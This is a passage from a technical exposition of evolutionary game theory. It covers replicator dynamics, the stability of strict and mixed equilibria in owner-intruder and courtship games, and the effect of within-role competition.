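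Ritzberger and Weibull (1995), in *Evolutionary Selection in Normal–Form Games*, also asked when a whole face attracts. A face consists of all the states that use only certain strategies from each population. For example, suppose population 1 wants to match and population 2 wants to differ, and each population also has a third strategy that always earns less than the other two. The third strategies die out, so paths approach the face on which nobody uses them, although no single point there attracts. They identified the faces that are asymptotically stable under every rule in a certain class. Each of these faces contains a connected group of equilibria such that every game with slightly different payoffs has an equilibrium close to the group.

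Volume preservation is special to the replicator equation. Other payoff-monotone rules can contract volume, which is why a mixed pair can attract under Maynard Smith's version of the equation. But Hofbauer shows that, apart from degenerate cases, small disturbances near an equilibrium that uses all strategies grow or shrink under these rules at the replicator equation's rates multiplied by a common factor. An equilibrium that repels nearby paths in some direction at an exponential rate under the replicator equation therefore does so under the other rules too.

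### Stability in the owner-intruder contest

The contest between owners and intruders illustrates this numerically. The eigenvalues at a rest point are the rates at which small deviations from it grow, and a negative eigenvalue means that the deviation dies out. At a corner of the square, the eigenvalues are the growth rates of the two absent strategies, given in the previous section.

At the mixed pair, write p for the small deviation of x₁ from 1/2 and q for the small deviation of y₁ from 3/4. In the replicator equations, the factors x₁(1 − x₁) and y₁(1 − y₁) are 1/4 and 3/16 there, and Hawk's advantage is −2q for owners and −2p for intruders, so

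dp/dt ≈ ¼ × (−2q) = −0.5q

dq/dt ≈ 3/16 × (−2p) = −0.375p.

Differentiating the first equation and inserting the second gives d²p/dt² ≈ 0.5 × 0.375 × p = 0.1875p. The solutions grow or shrink at the rate √0.1875 ≈ 0.433.

| Hawks among owners | Hawks among intruders | Eigenvalues | Nearby paths |
|---|---|---|---|
| all | none | −1.5 and −1 | approach |
| none | all | −0.5 and −1 | approach |
| all | all | 0.5 and 1 | leave |
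| none | none | 1.5 and 1 | leave |
| 1/2 | 3/4 | 0.433 and −0.433 | approach along one curve, otherwise leave |

The mixed pair is a saddle. If both populations deviate in the same direction, with q = 0.866p, the deviation dies out. If they deviate in opposite directions, with q = −0.866p, it doubles about every 1.6 units of time. Most deviations combine the two, so the growing part eventually dominates. Hofbauer shows that in games of any size, the eigenvalues at an equilibrium with all strategies in use come in pairs of opposite sign. If some paths approach the equilibrium exponentially in one direction, other paths therefore leave it equally fast in another. In some games the pairs are imaginary, and nearby paths circle the equilibrium, at least at first (see the next section).

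The curve of paths that approach the saddle runs from the all-Dove corner to the all-Hawk corner and separates the two basins, the sets of starting points from which the populations reach one convention or the other. To find it, divide one replicator equation by the other and collect the terms in x₁ on one side:

(1 − 2x₁) / (x₁(1 − x₁)) dx₁ = (1.5 − 2y₁) / (y₁(1 − y₁)) dy₁.

Integrating both sides shows that x₁(1 − x₁) divided by y₁^1.5 (1 − y₁)^0.5 stays constant along every path. At the mixed pair this ratio is about 0.77, so on the border

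x₁(1 − x₁) = 0.77 y₁^1.5 (1 − y₁)^0.5.

If half the intruders are Hawks at the start, more than 26 per cent of owners must be Hawks for the populations to evolve to the convention in which owners fight. If 90 per cent of intruders are Hawks, more than 71 per cent of owners must be. About 68 per cent of the starting points in the square lead to that convention, and the rest lead to the paradoxical one.

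In a single population whose members take both roles, the shares of all four plans (HH, HD, DH and DD) matter. Because a plan's payoff is the sum of what it earns as owner and as intruder, the product of the shares of HD and DH, divided by the product of the shares of HH and DD, never changes. Each value of this ratio defines a surface of states with its own saddle. Hofbauer and Sigmund show that in games of this type almost all paths still end with everyone using HD or everyone using DH.

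### How often a strict equilibrium exists

Strict equilibria are much easier to find than mixed ones. In a table of both populations' payoffs, a cell is a strict equilibrium if population 1's payoff is higher than its payoff in any other cell of the column, and population 2's payoff is higher than its payoff in any other cell of the row. With a thousand strategies on each side, a computer can check all million cells almost instantly.

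In the three-by-two game from the section on computing equilibria, only row 1 with column 1 gets both marks. It is the only one of the game's three equilibria that attracts nearby paths. The equilibrium that mixes rows 2 and 3 does not attract them, although its index is +1.

This is consistent with the evidence that finding an equilibrium of index +1 is hard, because every nondegenerate bimatrix game has such an equilibrium but many have no strict one. The scan either lists every strict equilibrium or shows that there are none, in which case one would have to search for a mixed equilibrium by slower methods.

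Suppose each population has n strategies, and every payoff is drawn independently from the same continuous distribution. In any given cell, the row population's payoff is the highest in its column with probability 1/n, and the column population's payoff is the highest in its row with the same probability. The cell is therefore a strict equilibrium with probability 1/n², and since there are n² cells, the expected number of strict equilibria is exactly 1, whatever the size of the game.

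The chance of having none follows from counting sets of cells. Two strict equilibria cannot share a row or a column, and there are C(n, k)² k! ways to choose k cells that do not, where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things out of n. All k of them are strict equilibria with probability 1/n²ᵏ. Adding and subtracting these probabilities to correct for double counting gives

P(none) = 1 − 1 + C(n, 2)² 2!/n⁴ − C(n, 3)² 3!/n⁶ + …

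As n grows, the term for k cells approaches 1/k!, and the sum approaches 1 − 1 + 1/2 − 1/6 + … = 1/e.

| Strategies in each population | Chance that no strict equilibrium exists |
|---|---|
| 2 | 12.5% |
| 3 | 21.4% |
| 10 | 32.8% |
| very many | 36.8% |

So in more than a third of large random games, no state pair attracts all its neighbours under the replicator equation. Real payoffs are not independent, though, and whether a strict equilibrium exists depends heavily on how the two sides' interests are related. If both populations always earn the same payoff, the cell with the highest payoff is a strict equilibrium, so there is always at least one.

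If one side's gain is always the other's loss, as is roughly true of a parasite and its host, strict equilibria become rare. A strict equilibrium then requires a cell where population 1's payoff is the highest in its column and the lowest in its row. With n strategies on each side, the chance that such a cell exists is (n!)²/(2n − 1)!, which is two thirds for two strategies but about 1 in 9,200 for ten.

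### Which strict equilibrium the populations reach

When there are several strict equilibria, each attracts the population states near it, but sometimes the payoffs leave only one. For example, two animals might contest a prize worth 2 to each, where an injury lowers the payoff by 4 and both can see which animal is stronger. If the stronger one would win a fight with probability greater than two thirds, it gains by fighting even against a Hawk. According to *Evolution and the Theory of Games*, the paradoxical convention, in which the stronger animal gives way, is then no longer an equilibrium. With smaller differences in strength, both conventions remain equilibria.

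If several strict equilibria remain, the starting state and the relative speeds of the two populations determine which one is reached. Their basins of attraction can differ greatly in size. Milchtaich (2017), in *Static Stability in Games Part II*, discusses a game in which both sides earn 1 if both choose their first strategy, 100 if both choose their second, and 0 otherwise. Both matching pairs are strict equilibria, but the second strategy earns more against any population in which more than 1 in 101 individuals use it. Under the replicator equation, both populations converge to the second strategy even if only 2 per cent of each use it at the start.

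Milchtaich proposes comparing two strict equilibria by moving the players from one to the other, one at a time, adding up each mover's change in payoff, and averaging the sums over the possible orders. Suppose the owner-intruder contest starts at the convention in which owners fight. If the owner switches first, it loses 1.5 and the intruder then gains 1. If the intruder switches first, it loses 1 and the owner then gains 0.5. Switching to the paradoxical convention therefore brings a net loss of 0.5 in either order, and switching back brings a net gain of 0.5. The comparison assumes that payoffs in the two roles are on the same scale, as Milchtaich acknowledges, and it concerns a complete switch from one convention to the other. Both conventions are stable against small deviations by his definition, which in bimatrix games is also satisfied by exactly the strict equilibria.

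Over very long periods, chance can move finite populations from one strict equilibrium to another, and the starting state loses its influence. Mohammadi, Gao and Zhang (2026), in *Entropic Risk-Sensitive Evolutionary Learning and Equilibrium Selection in Coordination Games*, analyse a model in which one randomly chosen individual reconsiders its strategy at each step. The individual usually chooses the best response, but with a small probability it mistakenly chooses the other strategy. As mistakes become rarer, the populations spend nearly all their time at the equilibrium that takes more mistakes to leave.

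Their model covers the owner-intruder contest if one swaps the names of the intruders' strategies. With 100 owners and 100 intruders, the population leaves the convention in which owners fight if 50 owners become Doves by mistake, which makes fighting as good as retreating for intruders, or if 75 intruders become Hawks, so leaving takes at least 50 mistakes. It leaves the paradoxical convention if 50 owners become Hawks or 25 intruders become Doves, so 25 mistakes are enough. In the long run, the owners therefore nearly always fight and the intruders retreat.

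The number of mistakes needed to upset a convention depends on the population sizes. With 40 owners and 100 intruders, 20 mistaken owners are enough to upset either convention, so the number of mistakes gives no reason to favour one over the other.

Attitudes to risk also matter when individuals learn rather than inherit their strategies. In the model of Mohammadi and colleagues, a risk-averse individual gives extra weight to bad outcomes. An owner with risk aversion of 1 on their scale would value an uncertain payoff R at −ln E[e^(−R)], where E is the average over possible opponents. It would fight only if at least 79 per cent of intruders were Doves, instead of 25 per cent. If the intruders care only about average payoffs, 22 mistaken intruders are now enough to end the convention in which owners fight, while ending the paradoxical one takes 50 mistakes. Risk-averse owners would therefore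 end up giving way. The replicator equation has no such effect, because in it strategies spread according to their average payoffs.

The time it takes to switch conventions depends on the number of mistakes needed. Suppose each intruder has a 1 per cent chance of making a mistake at any moment. With 100 intruders under the paradoxical convention, the chance that at least 25 are Doves at once is about 1 in 10²⁷. With only 10 intruders, three mistakes are enough, and the chance is about 1 in 9,000. Rare mistakes can therefore move a small group from one convention to the other, but a large population is likely to keep whichever convention it reached first.

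## Mixed equilibria: saddle points, cycles and time averages

One in eight random games with two strategies in each role has a mixed pair as its only equilibrium. Under the replicator equation, no mixed pair attracts all the paths around it. Depending on the payoffs, paths either pass close to the mixed pair on their way to a pure pair or circle it forever. The mixed pair helps locate the border between two outcomes when paths pass it, and gives the populations' average strategy frequencies over time when they circle it.

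### Saddle or centre

Write F(y₁) again for the payoff advantage of strategy 1 in population 1, and G(x₁) for its advantage in population 2. Let f be the amount by which F changes per unit of y₁, and g the amount by which G changes per unit of x₁. These are the cross-effects, the influence of each population on selection in the other. For small deviations p and q from a mixed pair (x̂, ŷ), the replicator equations become

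dp/dt ≈ x̂₁x̂₂ f q

dq/dt ≈ ŷ₁ŷ₂ g p.

As before, the two equations combine into d²p/dt² ≈ k p, with k = x̂₁x̂₂ŷ₁ŷ₂ f g. The four shares are positive, so k has the same sign as fg.

If f and g have the same sign, k is positive and deviations grow or shrink at the rate √k. The pair is then a saddle, as in the contest between owners and intruders, where both cross-effects are −2. If the signs differ, k is negative and the deviations oscillate with a period of 2π/√(−k), so the pair looks like a centre. Dubey and colleagues point out that this calculation cannot prove that the paths close, because it omits small terms that could make them drift inwards or outwards. For two strategies in each role, a conserved quantity determines whether the paths close, as the next example shows.

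A saddle lies on the border between two basins, and sometimes its position is enough to find the whole border. *Mutualism and evolutionary multiplayer games* (Gokhale and Traulsen, 2013) studies two species that help each other. If at least one of two partners is generous, both get a benefit of 2, and the generous ones share a cost of 1. Generosity is the better strategy when fewer than two thirds of the other species are generous. Within a single species, selection would bring the generous share to two thirds and keep it there. With two species, the point where both have this share is a saddle, and the populations evolve until one species is generous and the other selfish.

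If one species evolves far faster than the other, it settles on its best response before the slow species has changed noticeably. When fewer than two thirds of the slow species are generous, the fast species becomes generous, and selfishness then does better in the slow one. The border is therefore a straight line at the slow species' equilibrium share, and the slow species ends up selfish from two thirds of all starting points. Gokhale and Traulsen, following Bergstrom and Lachmann, call this advantage the Red King effect. The advantage reverses in groups of twenty, where the mixed equilibrium moves to a generous share of 6.3 per cent in each species. The slow species then gets the better outcome from only about 6 per cent of starting points.

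### Dawkins's courtship game

Richard Dawkins's courtship game, often called the battle of the sexes, is the standard example of a centre. A child adds 15 to each parent's payoff, and rearing it subtracts 20 in total. A faithful male shares this loss, and a philanderer leaves all of it to the female. A coy female insists on a long courtship, which subtracts 3 from each partner's payoff and which a philanderer refuses. A fast female mates at once.

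If a faithful male meets a coy female, each gets 15 − 10 − 3 = 2. The other payoffs follow in the same way, with the male's first in each cell:

| Male | Coy female | Fast female |
|---|---|---|
| Faithful | 2, 2 | 5, 5 |
| Philandering | 0, 0 | 15, −5 |

Let x₁ be the share of faithful males and y₁ the share of coy females. When paired with a coy female, a faithful male gets 2 more than a philanderer would, and when paired with a fast one he gets 10 less, so the average advantage of being faithful is 12y₁ − 10. When paired with a faithful male, a coy female gets 3 less than a fast one would, and when paired with a philanderer she gets 5 more, so the average advantage of being coy is 5 − 8x₁. The only equilibrium is mixed, with 5/8 of males faithful and 5/6 of females coy, and gives average payoffs of 2.5 to males and 1.25 to females.

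The cross-effects are 12 and −8, so small deviations oscillate. Here k is −3.125, which gives a period of about 3.6 units of time. To see whether the paths close, divide one replicator equation by the other, as for the border in the owner-intruder contest, and integrate. The result is that

H = 5 ln x₁ + 3 ln x₂ + 10 ln y₁ + 2 ln y₂

never changes along a path. H is highest at the equilibrium, falls steadily in every direction away from it, and goes to minus infinity at the edges of the square. The points with any given lower value of H therefore form a closed loop around the equilibrium. A path has to stay on its loop, and since there is no rest point there, it goes all the way round and returns to where it started.

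Suppose half the males are faithful and half the females are coy. With so many fast females, philandering spreads until only 21 per cent of males are faithful. By then, five in six females are coy. As coyness spreads further, faithful males do better than philanderers and recover. Coyness peaks at 98.5 per cent. By then most males are faithful again, so a long courtship is a waste and fast females increase. Faithful males peak at 93 per cent, then decline as philanderers find more fast females. Coyness falls to 48 per cent before the cycle begins again.

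Hofbauer compares these equations to those for predators and prey, whose numbers rise and fall similarly. Large loops take longer than small ones because the populations change slowly when one strategy is rare. When Ruiz-Serra and colleagues replace expected payoffs with logarithmic scores, all loops in a matching game take the same time.

### Averages over a cycle

The populations in this game never come to rest at the equilibrium unless they start there, but their average over a full loop is exactly the equilibrium. The proof uses the logarithm of the ratio of the two male shares, which changes at a rate equal to the payoff advantage:

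d/dt ln(x₁/x₂) = 12y₁ − 10.

After one loop the male shares return to their starting values, so the logarithm does too, and its rate of change averages zero over the loop. The average of 12y₁ − 10 is therefore zero, so the average share of coy females is 10/12, or 5/6. The same argument for the females' ratio gives an average share of 5/8 for faithful males.

The average payoffs over a loop also equal those at the equilibrium. The logarithm of x₁ changes at a rate equal to the payoff of faithful males minus the male average. This difference averages zero over a loop, and faithful males earn on average what they would against the average female population, namely 2.5. So males average 2.5 and females 1.25.

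Averaged over a loop, each type of encounter is also as frequent as at equilibrium. The logarithm of x₂ changes at the rate −x₁(12y₁ − 10), which must average zero, so the average of x₁y₁ is 5/6 of the average of x₁. Faithful males therefore meet coy females in 25/48 of all encounters, or 52 per cent. A biologist who pooled records from a whole cycle could not tell this population from one that never changed, but a survey in a single season might find 21 per cent of males faithful, or 93 per cent.

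The result does not require closed loops or two strategies. Let ȳ be the average state of population 2 from the start up to time T. In any bimatrix game, integrating the replicator equation gives

ln(xᵢ/xₖ) at time T − ln(xᵢ/xₖ) at the start = T × ((Aȳ)ᵢ − (Aȳ)ₖ).

If every share stays above a fixed positive number, the left side stays bounded. Dividing by T shows that the payoffs of all strategies against ȳ become equal as T grows. Equal payoffs are the condition for an equilibrium that uses all strategies, so if there is only one such equilibrium, the averages converge to it.

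Without the floor, the time average can fail to converge to the mixed pair. In the owner-intruder contest, the populations approach a pure convention, so some shares go to zero and the average goes to that convention instead. In other games, paths spiral outward towards the edge. They stay near each corner longer than near the one before, long enough to pull the whole average towards it. Hofbauer and Sigmund describe this for a rock-paper-scissors game within one population, where a loss lowers the payoff by more than a win raises it. There the average doesn't converge but keeps moving around a triangle.

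The averages can also miss the equilibrium when the paths are closed loops, if individuals imitate by another rule. Suppose that each individual occasionally compares itself with another of its sex and always copies the more successful one, however small the difference. The logarithm of x₁/x₂ then rises at a constant rate when more than 5/6 of females are coy, and falls at the same rate when fewer are. Since the logarithm returns to its starting value after each loop, the coy share spends equal times above and below 5/6, which is therefore its median over time but not its mean. On a loop where the coy share swings between 40 and 97 per cent, its mean is 78 per cent, compared with about 83 per cent at the equilibrium.

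### The three equilibria of the three-by-two game

The game with three rows and two columns from the section on computing equilibria has an attractor, a saddle and a centre. Its rows have payoffs 3, 2 + 3y₂ and 6y₂, where y₂ is the share of population 2 using column 2. Column 2's advantage over column 1 is 4x₂ − x₁ − 2x₃.

| Equilibrium | Eigenvalues | Nearby paths |
|---|---|---|
| row 1 with column 1 | −1, −1 and −3 | approach |
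| rows 1 and 2, mixed 4 to 1 | 0.73, −0.73 and −1 | most leave |
| rows 2 and 3, mixed 1 to 2 | ±0.94i and −1 | approach loops around it |

The states that mix rows 1 and 2 and leave out row 3 form a square. On it, row 1's advantage over row 2 falls as column 2 becomes more common, and column 2's advantage falls as row 1 becomes more common. These cross-effects are −3 and −5, so the mixed equilibrium on the square is a saddle. Row 3 earns 2 there while rows 1 and 2 earn 3, so if a few individuals use row 3, it dies out at rate 1. The paths that approach the saddle form a surface, which separates nearby starting points that lead to the pure equilibrium from those that lead away towards column 2.

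On the square without row 1, the cross-effects of rows 2 and 3 with the columns are −3 and 6, and the equilibrium is a centre. Row 1 earns 3 at this equilibrium and the other two rows earn 4, so a small group using row 1 shrinks at rate 1. The average payoff over any loop on the square is also 4, by the argument in the previous section, so a small group using row 1 also shrinks at an average rate of 1 around every loop. On a large loop the group may grow for a while, since row 1 is the best strategy when column 1 is common. If users of row 1 are not rare initially, the populations may escape to the pure equilibrium.

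To follow what happens to nearby paths, take the quantity that is constant on this square,

V = 2(⅓ ln x₂ + ⅔ ln x₃) + ⅓ ln y₁ + ⅔ ln y₂,

which is highest at the equilibrium. When row 1 is present, V changes at the rate x₁(11y₂ − 16/3). Near the equilibrium, where y₂ is about 2/3, this rate is positive. While row 1 disappears, V therefore rises, and the populations move somewhat closer to the equilibrium. Once row 1 has gone V is constant, and the populations stay on a loop. This equilibrium is Lyapunov stable but attracts almost no path to itself, even though it draws in the paths around it.

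### Games that amount to zero-sum

The courtship game is not a game of pure conflict, since both sexes do better if faithful males meet fast females than if they meet coy ones. But adding constants to the columns of A and B does not change the motion, and multiplying all of B by a positive number changes only the females' speed. After such changes, with the females' payoffs multiplied by 1.5, the males' payoffs are

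| Male | Coy female | Fast female |
|---|---|---|
| Faithful | 2 | −2.5 |
| Philandering | 0 | 7.5 |

and the females' payoffs are the same numbers with the opposite sign. Each male strategy still gains or loses 2 and 10 against the other, as in the original game. The females' differences of 3 and 5 have become 4.5 and 7.5. A game that one can turn into a zero-sum game in this way is a rescaled zero-sum game. If the changes instead give both sides the same payoffs, it is a rescaled partnership game.

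Dubey and colleagues note that every game with two strategies on each side is either a zero-sum game or a partnership game. (This leaves aside borderline cases in which a cross-effect is zero.) If the cross-effects have opposite signs, the game is zero-sum, and any mixed pair that uses all strategies is a centre. If they have the same sign, it is a partnership game, and any such pair is a saddle. Most games with more strategies are neither. With three strategies on each side, each population has four independent cross-effects, and the game is one of the two kinds only if each of the four in B is the same multiple of its counterpart in A. Randomly drawn payoffs never meet this condition exactly.

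In a rescaled zero-sum game with an equilibrium (x̂, ŷ) that uses all strategies, the sum

x̂₁ ln x₁ + x̂₂ ln x₂ + … + c (ŷ₁ ln y₁ + ŷ₂ ln y₂ + …)

is constant along every path, where c is the factor by which one multiplies B. For the courtship game c is 1.5, and multiplying the sum by 8 gives H. The sum is highest at the equilibrium, so paths that start nearby stay nearby, and every such equilibrium is Lyapunov stable.

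With more than two strategies, a constant quantity no longer forces paths into closed loops, because the states that share its value form a surface or a larger space. Hofbauer and Sigmund mention an asymmetric rock-paper-scissors game with chaotic motion. *Evolutionary Game Theory Squared* (2020) proves that almost every path still returns arbitrarily close to its starting point again and again, even when several populations meet in pairs. The proof combines the preserved volume from the previous section with a guarantee that each path stays at least a fixed distance from the edges. A patch of states that keeps its volume inside a bounded region cannot keep moving into new places.

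*A stochastic variant of replicator dynamics in zero-sum games* (2023) shows that if a zero-sum game has no equilibrium that uses all strategies, every path converges to the boundary of the state space, where at least one strategy has vanished.

### Nash-Pareto pairs and Hofbauer's conjecture

Hofbauer and Sigmund identify these stable mixtures by a condition on payoffs, without equations of motion. A Nash equilibrium (x̂, ŷ) is a Nash-Pareto pair if newcomers cannot do better than the residents in both populations at once. More exactly, let x be a best response to ŷ, and y a best response to x̂. If x earns more than x̂ against y, then y must earn less than ŷ against x, and the same must hold with the populations exchanged.

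In the courtship game, let p be the newcomers' excess of faithful males and q their excess of coy females. When newcomers meet each other, the males earn 12pq more than resident males would, and the females earn 8pq less than resident females would. If one sex gains, the other loses, so the equilibrium is a Nash-Pareto pair. In the owner-intruder contest, let p and q be the newcomers' excess of Hawks among owners and among intruders. At the mixed equilibrium, both groups of newcomers earn 2pq less than residents would. If there are more Hawks among the new owners and fewer among the new intruders, both groups gain, so this equilibrium is not a Nash-Pareto pair.

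Hofbauer and Sigmund report a theorem that an equilibrium using all strategies is a Nash-Pareto pair exactly when the game is a rescaled zero-sum game. Ross Cressman's similar condition requires that, for every deviation, residents do strictly better than newcomers in at least one population. Only strict equilibria meet it. Dubey and colleagues explain that mixed pairs fail because, if only one population deviates, its newcomers tie with the residents, and the other population has no newcomers to compare. Mixed pairs can still be Nash-Pareto pairs because that condition allows ties.

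Are there other stable equilibria that use all strategies? Hofbauer examined games with three strategies in each population. The only candidates are equilibria at which all eigenvalues are imaginary, since otherwise the symmetry of the eigenvalues makes some deviations grow exponentially. Near such an equilibrium, small deviations consist of two oscillations with different periods. Let r₁ and r₂ be the squares of their sizes. Averaged over many turns, they change according to

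dr₁/dt = r₁(a r₁ − 2b r₂)

dr₂/dt = r₂(b r₂ − 2a r₁),

where a and b depend on the payoffs. If a is positive, the first oscillation grows when the second is absent, and if b is positive, the second grows when the first is absent. If both are negative, the two grow together whenever a r₁ equals b r₂. Unless a or b is zero, some nearby paths therefore leave. They leave very slowly, because the growth rates are proportional to r₁ and r₂ and vanish at the equilibrium. Hofbauer warns that anyone who wants to see this in a simulation has to be patient.

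For almost all payoffs, a and b are nonzero. The exceptions include rescaled zero-sum games and games with A = −B, where exchanging the populations and reversing time leaves the motion unchanged. In these games, most paths near the equilibrium stay on closed surfaces around it, but motion between the surfaces can be chaotic. With three strategies on each side, any further stable equilibrium would have to occur in a similarly special family of games.

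Hofbauer left open in 1996 whether isolated equilibria that use all strategies and are stable under the replicator equations exist only in rescaled zero-sum games. In 2003 he and Sigmund stated this as a conjecture, that every such equilibrium is a Nash-Pareto pair. No proof or counterexample seems to have appeared since.

### Discrete generations and normalised payoffs

The closed loops of the courtship game are a borderline case between stability and instability, so a small change to the rule can produce either one. A saddle, by contrast, normally remains a saddle under other payoff-monotone rules.

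Suppose that the generations do not overlap, and that each strategy's share in the next generation is its present share times its payoff, divided by the average payoff. Payoffs must be positive for this, so add a background payoff of 10 to every entry. For small deviations the rule gives

new p = p + 0.225q and new q = q − 0.099p.

The populations circle the equilibrium about once every 42 generations, and each turn is about 59 per cent larger than the last. They change direction only once per generation, so each step follows the tangent of the loop and ends a little outside it. With a background payoff of 100, the steps are shorter, so a turn takes about 360 generations and adds only 6 per cent.

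The order in which the sexes change also matters. Hofbauer proposed a version in which they take turns, so that females respond to the males' new shares. The outward steps of one sex then cancel those of the other. The motion preserves area, and simulated populations seem to stay on smooth closed curves.

Maynard Smith's continuous equation, with its division by the average payoff, looks like a smoothed version of the rule for separate generations, yet under it the populations spiral inwards. The proof adapts the area argument from the previous section. Let m be the males' average payoff, including the background. With the same rescaling of time as before, the share of faithful males changes at the rate

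F(y₁) / (m y₁y₂).

Now m depends on x₁. If faithful males do better than philanderers, a population with more of them has a higher average and therefore moves more slowly, so populations that are behind catch up. If faithful males do worse, their share is falling. The populations with fewer of them are then ahead and have the higher average, so those behind again catch up. The females' motion is compressed in the same way, so every patch of states shrinks. Closed loops are impossible because the area inside a loop would have to stay the same. Outward spirals near the equilibrium are impossible because they would enlarge the area. Nearby paths must therefore approach the equilibrium.

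The approach is slow because the compression weakens as F and G approach zero, and a large background payoff weakens it further. According to Hofbauer, the equilibrium of a zero-sum game attracts all paths on which every strategy is present. However, he also shows that with three strategies and a large enough background payoff, some centres repel paths under Maynard Smith's equation.

### Sampling and best responses

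Populations that learn their behaviour rather than inherit it can follow the same rules. *Sophisticated imitation in cyclic games* (Hofbauer and Schlag, 2000) studies individuals who sometimes observe others in their own role between rounds and then decide whether to copy them. In discrete time, the equilibrium is unstable. If each individual observes only one other, play moves away from it. If each observes two or more, a suitable imitation rule keeps play circling close to the equilibrium, as long as few individuals get to observe others in each round.

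As the samples get larger, the rule approaches Maynard Smith's equation. To see how this can happen, suppose an individual keeps looking at others until it copies one, and copies each with a probability proportional to the other's payoff. It ends up with strategy i with probability xᵢ(Ay)ᵢ / x·Ay, which is the strategy's share multiplied by its payoff and divided by the average payoff. Subtracting the old share gives Maynard Smith's equation.

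The loops stay closed in continuous time when each individual observes only one other. Rieder (2009) shows that, in all nondegenerate games with two strategies in each role, the paths have the same overall pattern as under the replicator equation whenever the rate of copying increases with the payoff difference.

Individuals may instead know which strategy is currently best, and a small fraction of them may switch to it at a steady rate. Each population then moves in a straight line towards its current best response. In the courtship game, let V be the most that a male could earn against the present females minus the lowest payoff to which females could hold the present males, using the zero-sum table above. V is zero only at an equilibrium. While males move towards row b and females towards column c, both amounts approach the entry in row b and column c at a rate equal to their distance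 from it, so V falls at a rate equal to its own value. If half of each sex use each strategy at the start, V falls from 2.75 to 0.14 in three units of time. The populations spiral into the equilibrium, changing direction more and more often.

The same argument works for all rescaled zero-sum games with any number of strategies. A parallel conjecture for these dynamics is that only rescaled zero-sum games can have a stable, isolated equilibrium that uses all strategies. *Piecewise Linear Hamiltonian Flows Associated to Zero-Sum Games* (2010) still described the conjecture as open.

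Best-response paths also explain how time averages behave under the replicator equation. According to Hofbauer, Sorin and Viossat (2007), the paths and the averages have very similar long-run behaviour in many games. In the formula for ln(xᵢ/xₖ) above, the difference in payoff against ȳ is multiplied by T, so after a long time even a small difference makes one strategy far more common than another. The present state x is therefore close to a best response to the past average ȳ. The average x̄ moves towards x at the rate 1/T, so it follows a best-response path ever more slowly. The averages reach an equilibrium where best-response paths do, and cycle where those paths cycle.

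### When males carry female strategies

If males can pass on female strategies, each individual carries a plan for both sexes, such as "faithful as a male, coy as a female". As with the plans for owners and intruders, the share of this plan times the share of "philandering and fast", divided by the product of the other two shares, never changes.

If the ratio is 1, the two halves of a plan are independent and the loops close as before. Hofbauer and Sigmund show that otherwise the populations generally spiral inwards on one side of 1 and outwards on the other. For the courtship game, the linearised equations give the direction. When the halves of the plans are linked, selection on one sex also changes the behaviour of the other, which adds a term to each sex's motion. Together, these terms make deviations from the equilibrium grow at a rate proportional to (12 − 8) times the covariance between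 being faithful and being coy. The deviations therefore grow if faithful males tend to carry genes for coyness, and die out if they tend to carry genes for fast mating.

Maynard Smith and Hofbauer (1986), in *The "Battle of the Sexes"*, modelled the genes explicitly, with one locus for each sex's behaviour. Their model has a stable limit cycle, a single loop that nearby paths approach from both sides. The populations therefore return to the same loop after a small disturbance, whereas under the replicator equation a disturbance moves them to a different loop, where they stay.

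## Competition inside each role and the payoff tests for stability

In a bimatrix game, nothing inside a population pushes back when one of its strategies becomes too common, and this is why mixed pairs do not attract there. But many animals also compete with members of their own role. Owners of neighbouring territories fight over boundaries, and males compete for the same females. With the within-role matrices C and D, the replicator equations become

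dxᵢ/dt = xᵢ ((Ay + Cx)ᵢ − x·(Ay + Cx))

dyⱼ/dt = yⱼ ((Bx + Dy)ⱼ − y·(Bx + Dy)).

With two strategies in each role, the advantage F of strategy 1 in population 1 now depends on both shares, and so does its advantage G in population 2. As before, f and g are the cross-effects, the amounts by which F changes per unit of y₁ and G per unit of x₁. Let c and d be the own-effects, the amounts by which F changes per unit of x₁ and G per unit of y₁. A negative own-effect means that a strategy becomes less profitable as it spreads in its own population. For small deviations p and q from a mixed pair,

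dp/dt ≈ x̂₁x̂₂ (c p + f q)

dq/dt ≈ ŷ₁ŷ₂ (g p + d q).

The pair attracts nearby paths if the two eigenvalues have a negative sum and a positive product, which means

x̂₁x̂₂ c + ŷ₁ŷ₂ d < 0 and cd > fg.

In a bimatrix game c and d are zero, so the sum is zero and no mixed pair meets the first condition.

A little competition inside each role is enough to turn a centre into an attractor. In the courtship game the cross-effects are 12 and −8, so fg is −96 and any two negative own-effects meet both conditions. Suppose the advantage of being faithful falls slightly as faithful males become more common, with an own-effect of −1, and the same holds for coy females, while the equilibrium stays where it was. The closed loops then become inward spirals, and near the equilibrium each turn is about half the size of the last.

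At a saddle the cross-effects have the same sign, so fg is positive and the own-effects have to outweigh it.

### Hawks and Doves that meet both populations

Suppose the resource is worth 2 to every player and an injury is worth −4. Two Hawks then earn −1 each and two Doves earn 1 each, and when a Hawk meets a Dove, the Hawk earns 2 and the Dove 0. If a share z of the opponents are Hawks, playing Hawk earns 1 − 2z more than playing Dove.

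Now let a share w of each individual's encounters be with its own population and the rest with the other. If M is the payoff matrix of a single encounter, then C and D are wM, and A and B are (1 − w)M. Hawk's advantages are

F = 1 − 2(w x₁ + (1 − w) y₁)

G = 1 − 2((1 − w) x₁ + w y₁).

Half Hawks in both populations is an equilibrium for every w. Near it, the sum and the difference of the deviations evolve separately:

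d(p + q)/dt ≈ −½ (p + q)

d(p − q)/dt ≈ ½ (1 − 2w)(p − q).

The eigenvalues are therefore −1/2 and (1 − 2w)/2. An overall excess of Hawks shrinks at the same rate whatever w is. A difference between the populations dies out only if w is above 1/2, when individuals meet their own population more often than the other. With w = 0.6, the difference halves about every 7 units of time and the overall excess about every 1.4.

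If everyone in population 1 is a Hawk and everyone in population 2 a Dove, a deviant in either population earns 1 − 2w less than the rest of its population. This pair and its mirror image are therefore strict equilibria when w is below 1/2. The Hawks then earn 2 − 3w and the Doves w, so with w = 0.4 they earn 0.8 and 0.4. When w is above 1/2, the half-and-half pair is the only equilibrium.

At exactly 1/2, F and G are equal, and every state pair with x₁ + y₁ = 1 is an equilibrium. The ratio of Hawks to Doves in one population, divided by the ratio in the other, then stays constant. Populations that start with 80 and 50 per cent Hawks settle at 67 and 33 per cent.

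In a single population without roles, the Hawk share goes to one half at the same rate of 1/2. Two populations that start with the same share of Hawks follow the same path, whatever w is, because every individual then faces the same mix of opponents. A single population cannot split into a fighting half and a retreating half, because its members have no roles to base the split on. A later section covers experiments that tested the threshold on people.

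The change is more gradual when the populations differ. Suppose the resource is worth 3 to every member of population 1 and 2 to every member of population 2, whichever population the rival comes from.

| Share w of encounters within the own population | Pairs that attract nearby paths |
|---|---|
| below 1/4 | all Hawks in 1 and all Doves in 2; all Doves in 1 and all Hawks in 2 |
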